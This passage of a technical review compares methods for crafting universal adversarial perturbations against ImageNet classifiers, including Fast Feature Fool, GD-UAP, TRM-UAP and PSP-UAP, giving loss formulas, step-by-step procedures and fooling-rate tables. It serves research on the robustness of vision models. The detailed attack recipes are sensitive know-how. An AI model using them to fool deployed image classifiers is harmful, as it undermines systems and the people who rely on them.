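| Flat images | 80.0% | 39.9% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.5% | 48.7% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 49.9% | 67.9% |
| Jigsaws, fixed frequency | 89.1% | 78.6% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Jigsaws, variable frequency | 91.1% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
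| ImageNet photographs | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 94.2% |

Patterns made from flat images, which have no content, still changed the labels of most photographs on three of the five networks. This is the most favourable result for blank images among the controlled experiments, but it varied widely by network. The flat-image pattern reached more than four-fifths of the photograph-trained pattern's fooling rate on VGG-16, but only a third on ResNet-152.

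The best empty image to start from differs by network. Gaussian noise does best on average, but flat images beat both kinds of noise on the two VGG networks. On ResNet-152, both kinds of noise beat flat images by 17 points or more.

Gaussian noise worked better than uniform noise on every network. Zhang and colleagues took their Gaussian noise from Mopuri and colleagues, who centre it on the average training colour and choose its spread so that 99.9% of values fall between 0 and 255. If Zhang and colleagues kept those settings, their Gaussian noise has about half the spread of uniform noise. The network may respond to this narrower noise more as it does to a photograph, but nobody has tested that here.

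Jigsaw images raise the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 39.9% with flat images to 87.6%, three points short of the rate with photographs, but on ResNet-152 they are still 25 points short. Photographs evidently contain something that helps perturbations fool ResNet-152 and that smooth patches of varying size do not reproduce.

### One kind of photograph is enough

A perturbation trained on photographs might work because its training images include all 1,000 kinds of object. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack Supplementary Material* by using only photographs of quilts.

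| Starting images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilts only | 93.2% | 85.7% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 77.6% |
| All classes | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |

The average fooling rate for quilts is 87.8%, a few percentage points better than for variable jigsaws. So a pattern made from quilt images can fool the network on photographs of other classes, such as buses. An obvious weakness of the experiment is that a quilt is itself a patchwork of coloured pieces, so quilts may be unusually good starting images for the same reason that jigsaws are. Zhang and colleagues also used other single classes and found that the dominant label changed with the class, but they give fooling rates only for quilts.

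A few photographs can also be enough. Zhang and colleagues used 32 photographs and varied them with small rotations, random crops and flips. The resulting patterns had fooling rates of 93.5% on VGG-16 and VGG-19 and 91.8% on ResNet-50. They attribute the poor results of earlier methods with so few photographs to overfitting, in which the pattern comes to depend on the particular pictures. Cropping and flipping make this less likely, but they don't help with a white image because they leave it unchanged.

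### Why flat images do moderately well in one study and fail in the other

On VGG-19, patterns made from white images had a fooling rate of 37.0% in the 2020 paper, and patterns made from flat images had a rate of 79.5% in the 2021 paper. Part of this difference comes from the papers' different goals. To change the label of a bus photograph, a pattern only has to raise the score of any one of the 999 other labels above that of "bus". To change the label to "sea lion", it has to raise the score of "sea lion" above that of "bus" and every other label, including those whose scores it has also changed. This is why the white-start pattern could change 37.0% of labels but almost never to "sea lion".

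It doesn't explain the gap between 37.0% and 79.5%, since both figures count any change of label. The most likely cause is the difference in losses. The sea lion loss only requires one logit to lead by 10 on the white image. There may be many ways to achieve that on an empty background, including some that depend on which units are active there. The cosine loss involves all 1,000 logits and keeps changing the pattern until the whole logit vector points the opposite way. That probably requires disrupting features that many labels share, which are more likely to matter on photographs as well.

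However, the two experiments differ in several ways, which makes them hard to compare. The 2021 paper doesn't describe its flat images. If they came in many colours, its pattern had to work on many different inputs, while the 2020 pattern had to work on only one. The two loops also enforce the budget differently. Neither paper tests the sea lion loss on jigsaws or the cosine loss on white images alone, and either experiment would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the images.

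Gaussian noise shows the same contrast, with 33.5% on VGG-19 in 2020 and 75.4% in 2021. The 2020 paper therefore shows that blank and noise images don't work for making a classifier output a chosen label with that loss, not that they don't work in general.

### The 2016 algorithm and its appetite for photographs

The original algorithm for universal perturbations is far more sensitive to its starting images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the perturbation by adding up the smallest changes that alter the labels of individual photographs. They approximate these changes with an existing attack called DeepFool.

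Each step moves one photograph just across its nearest decision boundary, so later steps, or the trimming that keeps the pattern within the size limit, can easily move it back. The pattern becomes universal only because the steps for thousands of photographs point partly in the same direction. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the photographs into a different order, they got a pattern nearly perpendicular to the first.

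The algorithm has little agreement between photographs to build on when it is given only a few. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one above, reran it on the usual five networks in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. Perturbations made from 10,000 photographs had an average fooling rate of 69.4% on the network they were made for. With 500 photographs, the average fell to 27.1%, and the rate on GoogLeNet was 15.9%. Even with 10,000 photographs, the rerun's rates were lower than the original ones, so the exact levels depend on the implementation, but the drop was large on every network.

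The cosine loss with flat images reached 62.1%, more than twice the result of the 2016 algorithm with 500 real photographs. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter more than whether the starting images are photographs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, makes a similar comparison for an early method that uses no photographs. The 2016 algorithm beat that method only with about 10,000 or more photographs.

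When Mopuri and colleagues gave the algorithm Gaussian noise in place of photographs, the resulting pattern changed GoogLeNet's label for 10.56% of photographs, about the same as random values within the budget (10.29%). With no images at all, the algorithm didn't converge. The noise result makes sense if the algorithm takes the shortest possible steps, because a step just long enough to move noise across a nearby decision boundary wouldn't be expected to move a photograph across a different one.

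### Substitute photographs and the curvature account

Mopuri and colleagues also ran the 2016 algorithm on 10,000 pictures from Places-205, a collection of scenes, to attack networks trained on ImageNet. The fooling rate was 73.1% on CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, and 28.2% on GoogLeNet. With ImageNet photographs, the algorithm reaches about 93% on CaffeNet and 79% on GoogLeNet.

They concluded that any method that works by pushing images across classification boundaries needs photographs from the network's own training distribution. Later results contradict this. The 2020 sea lion loss also pushes images across boundaries, and Zhang and colleagues used it with Places365 scenes to reach average fooling rates of 90.0% on AlexNet and 76.4% on GoogLeNet. Scene photographs are therefore good enough for this kind of method, but the 2016 algorithm uses them poorly.

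One possible reason is that a network trained to recognise objects has low confidence in its label for a landscape. If its top label leads by only a little, a very short step will change that label, and the algorithm will stop there. With a loss that requires a lead of 10, the algorithm keeps going. Neither group measured the leads, so this is a guess.

Zhang and colleagues see the comparison as evidence against the curvature account, which holds that universal perturbations exploit directions in which the decision boundary curves around most natural images. They argue that exploiting curvature is unnecessary because their method doesn't use the boundary's shape, isn't harmed by substitute photographs, and works better.

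That argument shows that an attacker doesn't have to calculate curvature, but not that the finished pattern avoids curved directions. The 2016 algorithm also ignores curvature, yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found that its patterns lie along curved directions. The sea lion patterns could easily do the same. Testing this would require measuring the boundary's curvature along those patterns, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

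The 28.2% result on GoogLeNet is a bigger problem for the curvature account than for the argument built on that account. If the curved directions are common to natural images, scene photographs should reveal them about as well as ImageNet photographs do. Defenders of the account could reply that the 2016 algorithm is a poor way to find such directions, and its results with 500 photographs support this. They could also say that the directions are common to ImageNet photographs but not to scene photographs. In that case, a blank image would be even less likely to reveal them.

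### Photograph-trained methods in 2025 and 2026

Variable jigsaws, which need no photographs, have passed the 82.5% that the 2016 algorithm averaged over the usual five networks in its original tests. But methods that use photographs have also improved. DM-UAP, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, averages 95.9% with 10,000 photographs on the networks it is made for.

DM-UAP makes the starting images harder to overcome. For each batch of photographs, it first adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the network's errors on them. It then alters the photographs slightly so that the adjusted network assigns their labels even higher confidence. Finally, it updates δ to increase the error. The permitted adjustments grow over 20 passes through the photographs, so the task starts easy and gets harder. A blank image is at the opposite extreme because it contains no object for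 δ to overcome.

With plenty of photographs, DM-UAP's extra computation adds little. The cosine loss already averaged 94.2% in 2021, and DM-UAP takes nearly two and a half hours to make a pattern for VGG-16, about five times as long as the plain method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues use as a baseline. DM-UAP helps more when photographs are scarce. With 500, it averages 92.3% on the networks its patterns are made for, against 86.6% for AT-UAP and 77.9% for SGA, the two strongest earlier methods in their comparison.

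Variable jigsaws are therefore about 12 points behind the best photograph-trained results. ResNet-152, one of the five networks, is 27 points behind and accounts for more than a quarter of that gap. Lee and colleagues report that their newer photograph-free method surpasses photograph-trained ones, but much of its advantage is in transfer to other models. That doesn't show that photographs have stopped helping on the network used to make the perturbation.

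Work published since then has mostly gone in other directions. Huang and colleagues aim their universal perturbations at CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, evolve patterns on ImageNet by trial and selection, without gradients, and compare them with other evolutionary methods. *LymphNode* (May 2026) still lists SGA and DM-UAP among the recent advances. It describes such methods as typically needing extensive training data, which overstates DM-UAP's needs, given its results with 500 photographs. *LymphNode* aims to lock a known network against unauthorised use, and it adopts GD-UAP, the photograph-free method of Mopuri and colleagues, because that method needs little setup.

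## Perturbations made by raising a network's activity

All the losses described so far use a classifier's logits, but the first photograph-free methods use the layers beneath them instead. Without a photograph there is no label to change, so Mopuri and Garg feed the perturbation to the network by itself and adjust it to maximize activity in every convolutional layer. These layers apply small filters across the whole picture. Those near the input typically respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects.

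The pattern is supposed to activate many of the same units when added to a photograph, producing enough extra activity to overwhelm the useful signal. Suppose one unit responds to wheels and another to fish scales, and a photograph of a bus gives them outputs of 9 and 1. A perturbation that adds 2 to the first and 12 to the second passes 11 and 13 to the next layer, which now has more evidence for a fish than for a bus. If it adds 12 to both, the next layer receives 21 and 13, and the wheel unit still leads by 8. So extra activity only fools the network if it is uneven, and the method doesn't guarantee that. Mopuri and Garg expect the errors in each layer to cause further errors in the next until the final label is wrong.

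### Fast Feature Fool step by step

Fast Feature Fool begins by filling δ with random values between −10 and +10. It feeds δ to the network and records the average activation in each of K convolutional layers. The loss is

L = −log(ā₁(δ) × ā₂(δ) × … × ā_K(δ))

where āᵢ(δ) is the average activation in layer i. Mopuri and Garg measure activations after the max(0, z) step, so the averages can't be negative. The Adam optimiser then changes δ to lower the loss, and the program clips every entry of δ back to between −10 and +10. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

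Within a few hundred steps, many entries of δ reach the limit, and clipping cancels any change that would take them past it. The program therefore scales δ down to between −5 and +5 every 300 steps, which keeps the pattern but lets its entries move in either direction again.

The loss has no minimum. Mopuri and Garg stop when it levels off or when the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images peaks, so images do help decide when to stop. A run took 54 seconds for CaffeNet and about two minutes for GoogLeNet, compared with over an hour and nearly four hours for the 2016 algorithm.

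An optimiser maximising the sum of the layers' average activations would concentrate on layers with large activations, whereas the product depends on each layer's proportional growth. If two layers have average activations of 100 and 1, raising the first to 102 adds 2 to the sum but only 2% to the product. Raising the second to 2 adds 1 to the sum but doubles the product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of logarithms, which avoids extremely small or large numbers.

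With the product, no layer's activations can stay near zero without making the loss very high. Mopuri and Garg write that the product forces activations to rise in every layer, which is slightly too strong, because a large rise in one layer can make up for a small fall in another. They found that the product gave stronger perturbations than a sum, but they don't give figures.

The gradient of this loss contains no information about how to switch on a unit that is off, so some later methods use the values before the max(0, z) step. One is the "dilate loss", which Zhang and colleagues describe in their 2021 survey.

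### Fooling rates on ImageNet and Places

The table shows Fast Feature Fool's results on ImageNet's validation photographs. VGG-F is a small network about as deep as CaffeNet. The last column averages the rates for patterns made on the other four networks.

| Network under attack | Pattern made on this network | Patterns made on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.6% | 48.1% |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 44.1% |
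| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 35.7% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 38.9% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 39.7% |

A pattern optimised without ever being combined with an image can evidently change most labels on a small network. On VGG-19, however, patterns made using the network itself change the label only four percentage points more often than patterns made using another network, so what the method finds there is mostly not specific to VGG-19.

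When Mopuri and Garg started from the finished VGG-F pattern instead of random values, the rates on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 rose by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

Mopuri and Garg then made patterns for networks trained on Places-205 and tested them on 20,500 of its scene photographs. The fooling rates were 87.6% on CaffeNet and 78.1% on GoogLeNet, both higher than on the ImageNet versions. The 2016 algorithm, using ImageNet photographs, reached 77.2% and 52.5% on the same networks. They don't report how often random values change a Places network's label, so the rates may be high partly because the labels are easy to change.

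In another test, Mopuri and Garg made a pattern on an ImageNet network and used it against a network of the same design trained on Places. The fooling rate changed by 4.0 points for VGG-16, 6.1 for GoogLeNet and 18.6 for CaffeNet. For patterns from the 2016 algorithm, the changes were 18.9, 24.5 and 30.1 points, respectively. They conclude that patterns made from photographs depend on the data they came from.

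The conclusion is fair for the changes in fooling rate, but the 2016 patterns start from much higher rates. If they began near their published 78% on VGG-16 and 79% on GoogLeNet, they would still fool about 59% and 54% after the move. Fast Feature Fool's patterns would fool about 43% and 50%, assuming its changes were also falls. An attacker without access to the Places networks might therefore still prefer the patterns made from photographs.

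### GD-UAP and the range problem

In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues revised the method and called it GD-UAP. They replaced each layer's average activation with its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as 4, 0, 0 and 0, but their norms are 2 and 4. The new loss therefore favours a few strong activations over many weak ones. With photographs as starting images, the change raised the fooling rate from 88.4% to 91.5% on CaffeNet, from 72.7% to 77.8% on VGG-16 and from 65.4% to 66.7% on ResNet-152.

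They also replaced the fixed 300-step schedule. GD-UAP instead halves δ once the share of its entries that have reached ±10 has almost stopped growing. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, describe the method as halving δ after every step, but halving that often would keep the pattern far below the budget.

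Without any starting image, the two changes together made little difference. GD-UAP's fooling rate was about four points higher than Fast Feature Fool's on VGG-F and CaffeNet and two points higher on GoogLeNet, but two to three points lower on the other two VGG networks.

A third change mattered more. When δ is the only input, the network receives values between −10 and +10. In the test, δ is added to a photograph whose colour values run from 0 to 255. Even after the average is subtracted, many of the photograph's values are more than ten times as large as any in δ, so the photograph largely determines which units are active. A δ optimised alone may raise the activity of units that the photograph switches off.

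Mopuri and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise, d, as a stand-in for photographs:

L = −Σ_d log(‖a₁(d + δ)‖ × … × ‖a_K(d + δ)‖)

Here aᵢ is the list of activations in layer i. This version is called the "range prior" because the noise matches photographs only in average colour and range. The noise has a standard deviation of a little under 40, so its values are much more widely spread than those of δ.

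To make the stand-in, the program generates one noise image twice as large as the network's input, takes random crops, and varies them by blurring and rotation. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the smoothness that blurring adds rather than from the range.

### Blank, noise and photographs under the same loss

In the last version, Mopuri and colleagues replaced d with training photographs. They kept the activation loss and used no labels. Their results therefore usefully compare starting images under a loss very different from the two in the previous section. The column for random values shows the fooling rate for a random, unoptimised δ.

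| Network | Random values | Blank (δ alone) | Gaussian noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% |
| Average | 10.3% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 81.3% |

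Perturbations made from a blank image fool all six networks, at three to seven times the rate of random values. On every network, starting from noise gives a higher fooling rate than starting from a blank image, and starting from photographs gives a higher rate still. Each of these two increases averages about 12 points.

The averages hide large differences between networks. On VGG-19, adding noise raises the rate by 24 points and photographs add another 11, so a realistic range of inputs removes most of the blank start's disadvantage. On ResNet-152, noise adds only 7.5 points and photographs add 29. A realistic range is not enough there, and the optimisation benefits from something else in photographs, presumably their shapes and textures. CaffeNet has little left to gain, since the blank start achieves 92% of the photograph start's effect after subtracting the rate for random values, compared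 with 53% on VGG-16 and 36% on ResNet-152.

Whether blank or noise images work better also depends on the loss. Flat images did better than Gaussian noise on both VGG networks with the cosine loss, but noise did much better on both with the activation loss. The same kind of noise gives 71.4% here, though it was nearly useless to the 2016 algorithm on GoogLeNet (10.6%). How well noise works as a starting image therefore depends on how the optimisation uses it.

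Patterns from a blank start were also somewhat more fragile. When Mopuri and colleagues saved the perturbed pictures as JPEG files at 75% quality, the blank-start pattern's fooling rate on GoogLeNet fell by about two-fifths, from 58.6% to 35.7%. The rates for the noise-start and photograph-start patterns fell by just over a quarter. But the rate for the 2016 algorithm's pattern fell by nearly half, so using photographs doesn't in itself make a pattern robust to compression. A filter that smooths pictures while preserving edges reduced all four patterns' fooling rates to between 17% and 23%, but it also lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy on clean photographs by more than nine points.

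### From activity on a blank input to errors on photographs

To explain why the method works, Mopuri and colleagues looked at VGG-16's last convolutional layer during a run with no starting image. They compared the size of its response to the perturbation δ alone, ‖f(δ)‖, with the size of the change in its response when δ is added to a photograph x, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖. The two sizes were strongly correlated but not equal. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that the network is not locally linear and that their method relies on the correlation instead.

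Their test requires more than local linearity. If the layer is linear near both inputs, the change on the photograph is about J(x)δ, where J is the matrix of the layer's gradients, and the response to δ alone is about f(0) + J(0)δ. Weng and colleagues give the first approximation in their account of another method. The two sizes can still differ if f(0) isn't zero or J(0) differs from J(x).

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the points come from one optimisation run, and both quantities are likely to rise as a random pattern turns into a structured one. It shows that activity on a blank input and disturbance on photographs grew together, as the method requires, but not that a finished pattern with higher activity will fool the network more often than one with lower activity.

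A second measurement, on 1,000 photographs, compares how much each finished pattern changes the input to VGG-16's last layer, relative to the size of the original input. The ratio was 0.87 for the blank-start pattern, 1.14 for the noise-start pattern and 3.17 for the photograph-start pattern, the same order as their fooling rates. The blank-start pattern's change was nearly as large as the original input but left more than half of the labels intact, which fits the point that extra activity has to be uneven to fool the network. The ratio for random values, 0.0006, looks too low, since it is hard to see how a change of 0.06% could alter 8.6% of labels.

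### Other tasks and later use

The loss doesn't involve labels, so Mopuri and colleagues could apply it unchanged to networks that aren't classifiers. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel, and researchers score how well its regions overlap with the true ones. A noise-start pattern cut one AlexNet-based network's score from 46.2 to 10.4, while random values only cut it to 45.7. In depth estimation, a network predicts how far away each part of a scene is. The share of pixels for which a ResNet-50-based network was close to the true distance fell from 82.9% to 68.8% when the pattern started from a blank image, 46.0% when it started from noise and 70.8% when it started from photographs. By squared error, however, the photograph-start pattern did by far the most damage, so the ranking of starting images can depend on the measure.

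Researchers still test models with Fast Feature Fool. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) includes it among the universal attacks tested on eight ImageNet models, seven of which learned their features without labels. Averaged over these attacks, accuracy fell by 38% for the most robust model and by 50% for the model trained with labels. The averages don't show the effect of photograph-free attacks separately.

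### Why deep networks lose more

ResNet-152 is vulnerable despite these low rates, but raising its activity on noise is a poor way to find its weaknesses. The cosine loss with photographs fools it 90.2% of the time. With the noise stand-in, the patterns that Mopuri and colleagues made on two small networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet, changed ResNet-152's label for 40.7% and 38.6% of photographs, slightly more than the 37.3% for the pattern made on ResNet-152 itself.

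The deepest layers are the likely cause. Each layer counts equally in the loss, so in a deep network much of the loss comes from layers far from the input. Blank images and photographs activate different units, and these differences can build up from layer to layer, so the deeper a layer is, the less its response to a blank image probably resembles its response to a photograph. Much of the optimisation may therefore raise activity that doesn't occur when the perturbation is added to a photograph.

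The best evidence for this comes from *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a later method that uses the same basic loss but leaves out some of the deepest layers. They chose how many to drop for each network. For the part of the loss that raises positive activations, they dropped none of AlexNet's layers, the deepest 20% for the two VGG networks, 40% for GoogLeNet and 70% for ResNet-152. They argue that layers near the input respond to generic patterns, while deep layers respond to more specific ones that don't help the attack. Their method also changes other parts of the loss, so its 67.5% fooling rate on ResNet-152 can't be attributed to dropping layers alone.

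On VGG-16, the relative change that Mopuri and colleagues' patterns caused on photographs grew with every layer, as they had predicted. This suggests that a deeper network gives errors more room to build up, but it doesn't show how well an optimisation on a blank image can find a pattern that causes them.

Depth can't be the whole explanation, though. GoogLeNet has 22 layers, more than VGG-19, yet the blank-start pattern fooled it more often (58.6% against 40.7%). ResNet-152 also differs from the others in having shortcuts that carry signals past groups of layers.

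The ranking of the networks isn't stable either. When Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP in a set-up matched to their own method, it fooled VGG-16 on 90.0% of photographs, VGG-19 on 87.3%, ResNet-152 on 46.0% and GoogLeNet on 45.9%. The VGG networks went from among the harder ones to fool to the easiest, and GoogLeNet did the reverse. The 90.0% on VGG-16 is also higher than the 77.8% that Mopuri and colleagues reached when they used real photographs to make the perturbation. Differences in implementation can evidently outweigh the effect of the starting image, so comparisons between starting images are only reliable within a single study.

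Both versions have low fooling rates on ResNet-152, but activation losses can do better. Lee and colleagues also use an activation loss, but they apply it to only some of the layers and use richer artificial inputs than plain noise. Their patterns fool ResNet-152 on 85.7% of photographs, 19 points more than GD-UAP achieved with patterns made from real photographs.

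## Synthetic images and simple patterns in place of photographs

Several methods replace blank images and plain noise with synthetic images that a network processes more like photographs. Between 2018 and 2025, such methods helped raise the average fooling rate of photograph-free perturbations from about 70% to 90% on the networks used to make them. Other researchers drew simple textures as perturbations without any optimisation, and some of these also fool classifiers surprisingly well.

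### Class impressions

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, use the network they are attacking to make their synthetic images. They fill an image with random values between 0 and 255, then change the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen label. The result, which they call a class impression, is a kind of fooling image with natural-looking patterns scattered across it at various angles.

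While generating each image, they repeatedly rotate it by up to 5 degrees, rescale it, crop it, shift its colours and add faint noise, so that the label doesn't depend on exact pixel values. They stop when the network's confidence reaches a level chosen at random between 55% and 99%, which produces a mix of easy and hard images. They make ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, or 10,000 images in total, the same as the number of photographs the 2016 algorithm used.

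Unlike a grey rectangle, an impression has a label that the network is fairly sure of, so an attack can simply try to change it. The loss is

L = −log(1 − p(x + δ))

where p is the probability that the network gives to the original label of impression x after the perturbation. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is 4.6, and at 0.5 it is 0.7.

Mopuri and colleagues train a generator network to turn ten random numbers into a perturbation within the budget of 10, rather than adjusting a single δ. A second term in the loss rewards the generator for producing perturbations with different effects, because it could otherwise learn to produce the same strong pattern every time.

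The table compares the results with Fast Feature Fool, which starts from a blank image, and with the 2016 algorithm, which uses photographs. The last two rows are averages over the six networks, the first for patterns tested on the network they were made on and the second for patterns tested on the other five.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | Class impressions | 2016 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
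| VGG-F | 81.6% | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 75.3% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 71.6% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.8% | 60.7% | 84.0% |
| Average, same network | 56.6% | 77.0% | 84.3% |
| Average, other networks | 36.0% | 56.1% | 52.3% |

Class impressions close most of the gap to photographs on every network except ResNet-152, where they are still 23 points behind. They do slightly better than photographs when the perturbation is tested on networks other than the source. The gain over Fast Feature Fool can't be attributed entirely to the impressions, because the loss and the generator are also new.

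Lee and colleagues object that images made by optimising a network's outputs are overfitted to that network, so perturbations made from them transfer poorly to others. This is a reasonable worry, since an impression of a squirrel monkey only has to be classified as one by the network that produced it. An experiment by Mopuri and colleagues supports the objection. When they made impressions and perturbations for CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 together, the average fooling rate on the other three networks was 68.5%, compared with 52.4% to 61.5% for generators trained on one of the three. Still, perturbations made from single-network impressions transferred better than those from the 2016 algorithm, which uses real photographs, so their overfitting can't be much worse than that algorithm's.

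Making 10,000 images by separate optimisation is also slow, and Liu and colleagues note that the computation required grows with the number of labels. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) applies a similar method, with a related kind of synthetic image, to classifiers with only ten labels each, for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Uncertainty and the ratio of activations

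PD-UA, a method that Hong Liu, Rongrong Ji and colleagues published in 2019, keeps the simpler inputs but adjusts δ to increase the network's uncertainty, which it estimates by repeated random sampling. According to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2021, this alone fooled VGG-16 on 48.5% of photographs. Adding a prior pattern raised the rate to 53.1%, and adding GD-UAP's noise stand-in for photographs raised it to 70.7%. On ResNet-152, however, the noise lowered the rate from 53.5% to 46.4%, so a realistic range of colours doesn't always help.

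In TRM-UAP, Liu and colleagues return to activations, but they also use the units that are off, which the earlier activation losses ignore. They maximise

Σᵢ log ‖cᵢ⁺‖ − α Σᵢ log ‖cᵢ⁻‖

where cᵢ⁺ holds the positive weighted sums in layer i, cᵢ⁻ holds the negative ones, and α sets how much the negative ones matter. Raising a unit's sum from −0.5 to −0.4 improves this score, although the unit's output is still 0. If the sum passes zero, the unit switches on and starts counting in the first term.

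The gradient of the second term is proportional to the size of each negative sum, so the term acts most strongly on the most negative units, which are the furthest from switching on. Liu and colleagues, however, expect the gain to come from units just below zero. When they removed the second term, fooling rates fell by roughly 8 to 18 points for patterns made on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

For TRM-UAP, Liu and colleagues start with images of Gaussian noise and jigsaws. They widen the spread of the noise and raise the frequency of the jigsaws during optimisation, because the optimisation has trouble converging if the complex images come first. TRM-UAP's average fooling rate is 86.4%, about two percentage points higher than that of the cosine loss with jigsaws.

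### PSP-UAP step by step

Lee and colleagues noticed that a classifier can give different labels to different parts of a half-finished perturbation, much as a street photograph can contain a car, a window and a dog. DenseNet-121 labelled one of their patterns, taken after 900 steps, "safe", but labelled enlarged pieces of the same pattern "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, uses pieces of the perturbation as starting images for improving that perturbation.

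It begins with random values of δ between −10 and +10. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The program generates random noise z and adds the current perturbation to it, giving z + δ.
2. It cuts ten random pieces out of this image and enlarges each to full size. These pieces, x₁ to x₁₀, play the part of photographs.
3. It adds δ to each piece and applies a random transformation T to the sum. T either rotates the image by up to 6 degrees, rescales it by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or cuts it into four blocks and shuffles them.
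4. It gives each piece a weight, which is larger if δ has so far had little effect on it.
5. It changes δ to increase the activations and clips the result to the budget.

The loss is

L = −Σₙ Σᵢ log( wₙ · ‖aᵢ(T(xₙ + δ))‖ )

where aᵢ is the list of activations in layer i and wₙ is the weight of piece n. Without the pieces, weights and transformations, this is GD-UAP's loss. Lee and colleagues also leave out the deepest layers of some networks, as TRM-UAP does. They keep all the convolutional layers of AlexNet and the VGG networks, the first 65% in ResNet-152 and the first 55% in GoogLeNet.

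To compute the weight, the program compares the network's label probabilities for the transformed piece with and without δ:

wₙ = 1 / KL(P‖Q)

P is the set of probabilities without δ, and Q is the set with δ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. A piece with a divergence of 0.1 gets a weight of 10, and one with a divergence of 2 gets a weight of 0.5. The optimisation should therefore concentrate on the pieces that δ has hardly affected.

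The published loss puts the weight inside the logarithm. Since log(w·a) equals log w + log a, a weight treated as a fixed number would only add a constant and would not affect the gradient. Reweighting did change the results, so the program presumably applies the weight in some other way.

No photograph enters the method's loss, but Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet training photographs to choose the transformation settings and the number of pieces. The program also checks the fooling rate at intervals and ends the run when the rate stops improving. The exact settings don't seem to matter much. One setting, which differs between networks, controls how sharply the probabilities in P and Q favour the top label. Fixing it at the same value for the five usual networks lowered the average fooling rate by at most about 2.5 points.

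### Which parts of PSP-UAP matter

Lee and colleagues tested the method with and without each part, using patterns made on ResNet-152. Pieces of the perturbation worked better as starting images than plain noise. Reweighting and transformations each increased the fooling rate, and the combination increased it most. Results were broadly similar on other networks, although the pieces made less difference on AlexNet, and reweighting alone lowered some rates for patterns made on VGG-19 and Inception-v3.

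Lee and colleagues also added the transformations to two earlier methods, GD-UAP and TRM-UAP. The transformations lowered the average fooling rate when the starting image was plain noise, but it rose well above the original rate when pieces of the perturbation were used instead. They conclude that transformations help only when the starting image has meaningful content to transform.

The formula suggests a less interesting explanation. T rotates, rescales and shuffles δ as well as the starting image, which makes the optimisation harder because δ has to work in all those altered forms. Noise gives little benefit in return, since rotated or shuffled noise is still noise and the starting images hardly become more varied. Transforming pieces of a structured pattern does add variety, because each transformation produces a different background.

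It's also unclear whether the pieces help because they contain recognisable features or because they mix fine and coarse detail. Enlarging a piece makes its pattern coarser, so a batch contains both kinds of detail, and this mix is also what makes jigsaws good starting images. The ablation compares the pieces only with noise, so it can't separate the two explanations. Enlarged pieces of a texture that the network can't identify would be a better control.

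### Fooling rates on the source network

PSP-UAP's average fooling rate on the networks it was made for is 89.95%, the highest among the photograph-free methods that Lee and colleagues compare.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine loss, jigsaws | 91.1% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| TRM-UAP | 93.5% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 67.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
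| AT-UAP-U | 96.7% | 94.5% | 92.9% | 73.2% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| PSP-UAP | 91.8% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 81.4% | 90.0% |

Nearly all of its lead comes from ResNet-152. It's the weakest of the four on GoogLeNet and the second weakest on AlexNet.

The AT-UAP-U result may be the more informative one for noise images. AT-UAP-U is the version of AT-UAP that uses no photographs. It builds a universal perturbation by applying single-image attacks to random noise. Noise worked very poorly with the 2016 algorithm, but AT-UAP-U reaches 88.0% with it. On AlexNet, it comes within half a point of the version that uses photographs.

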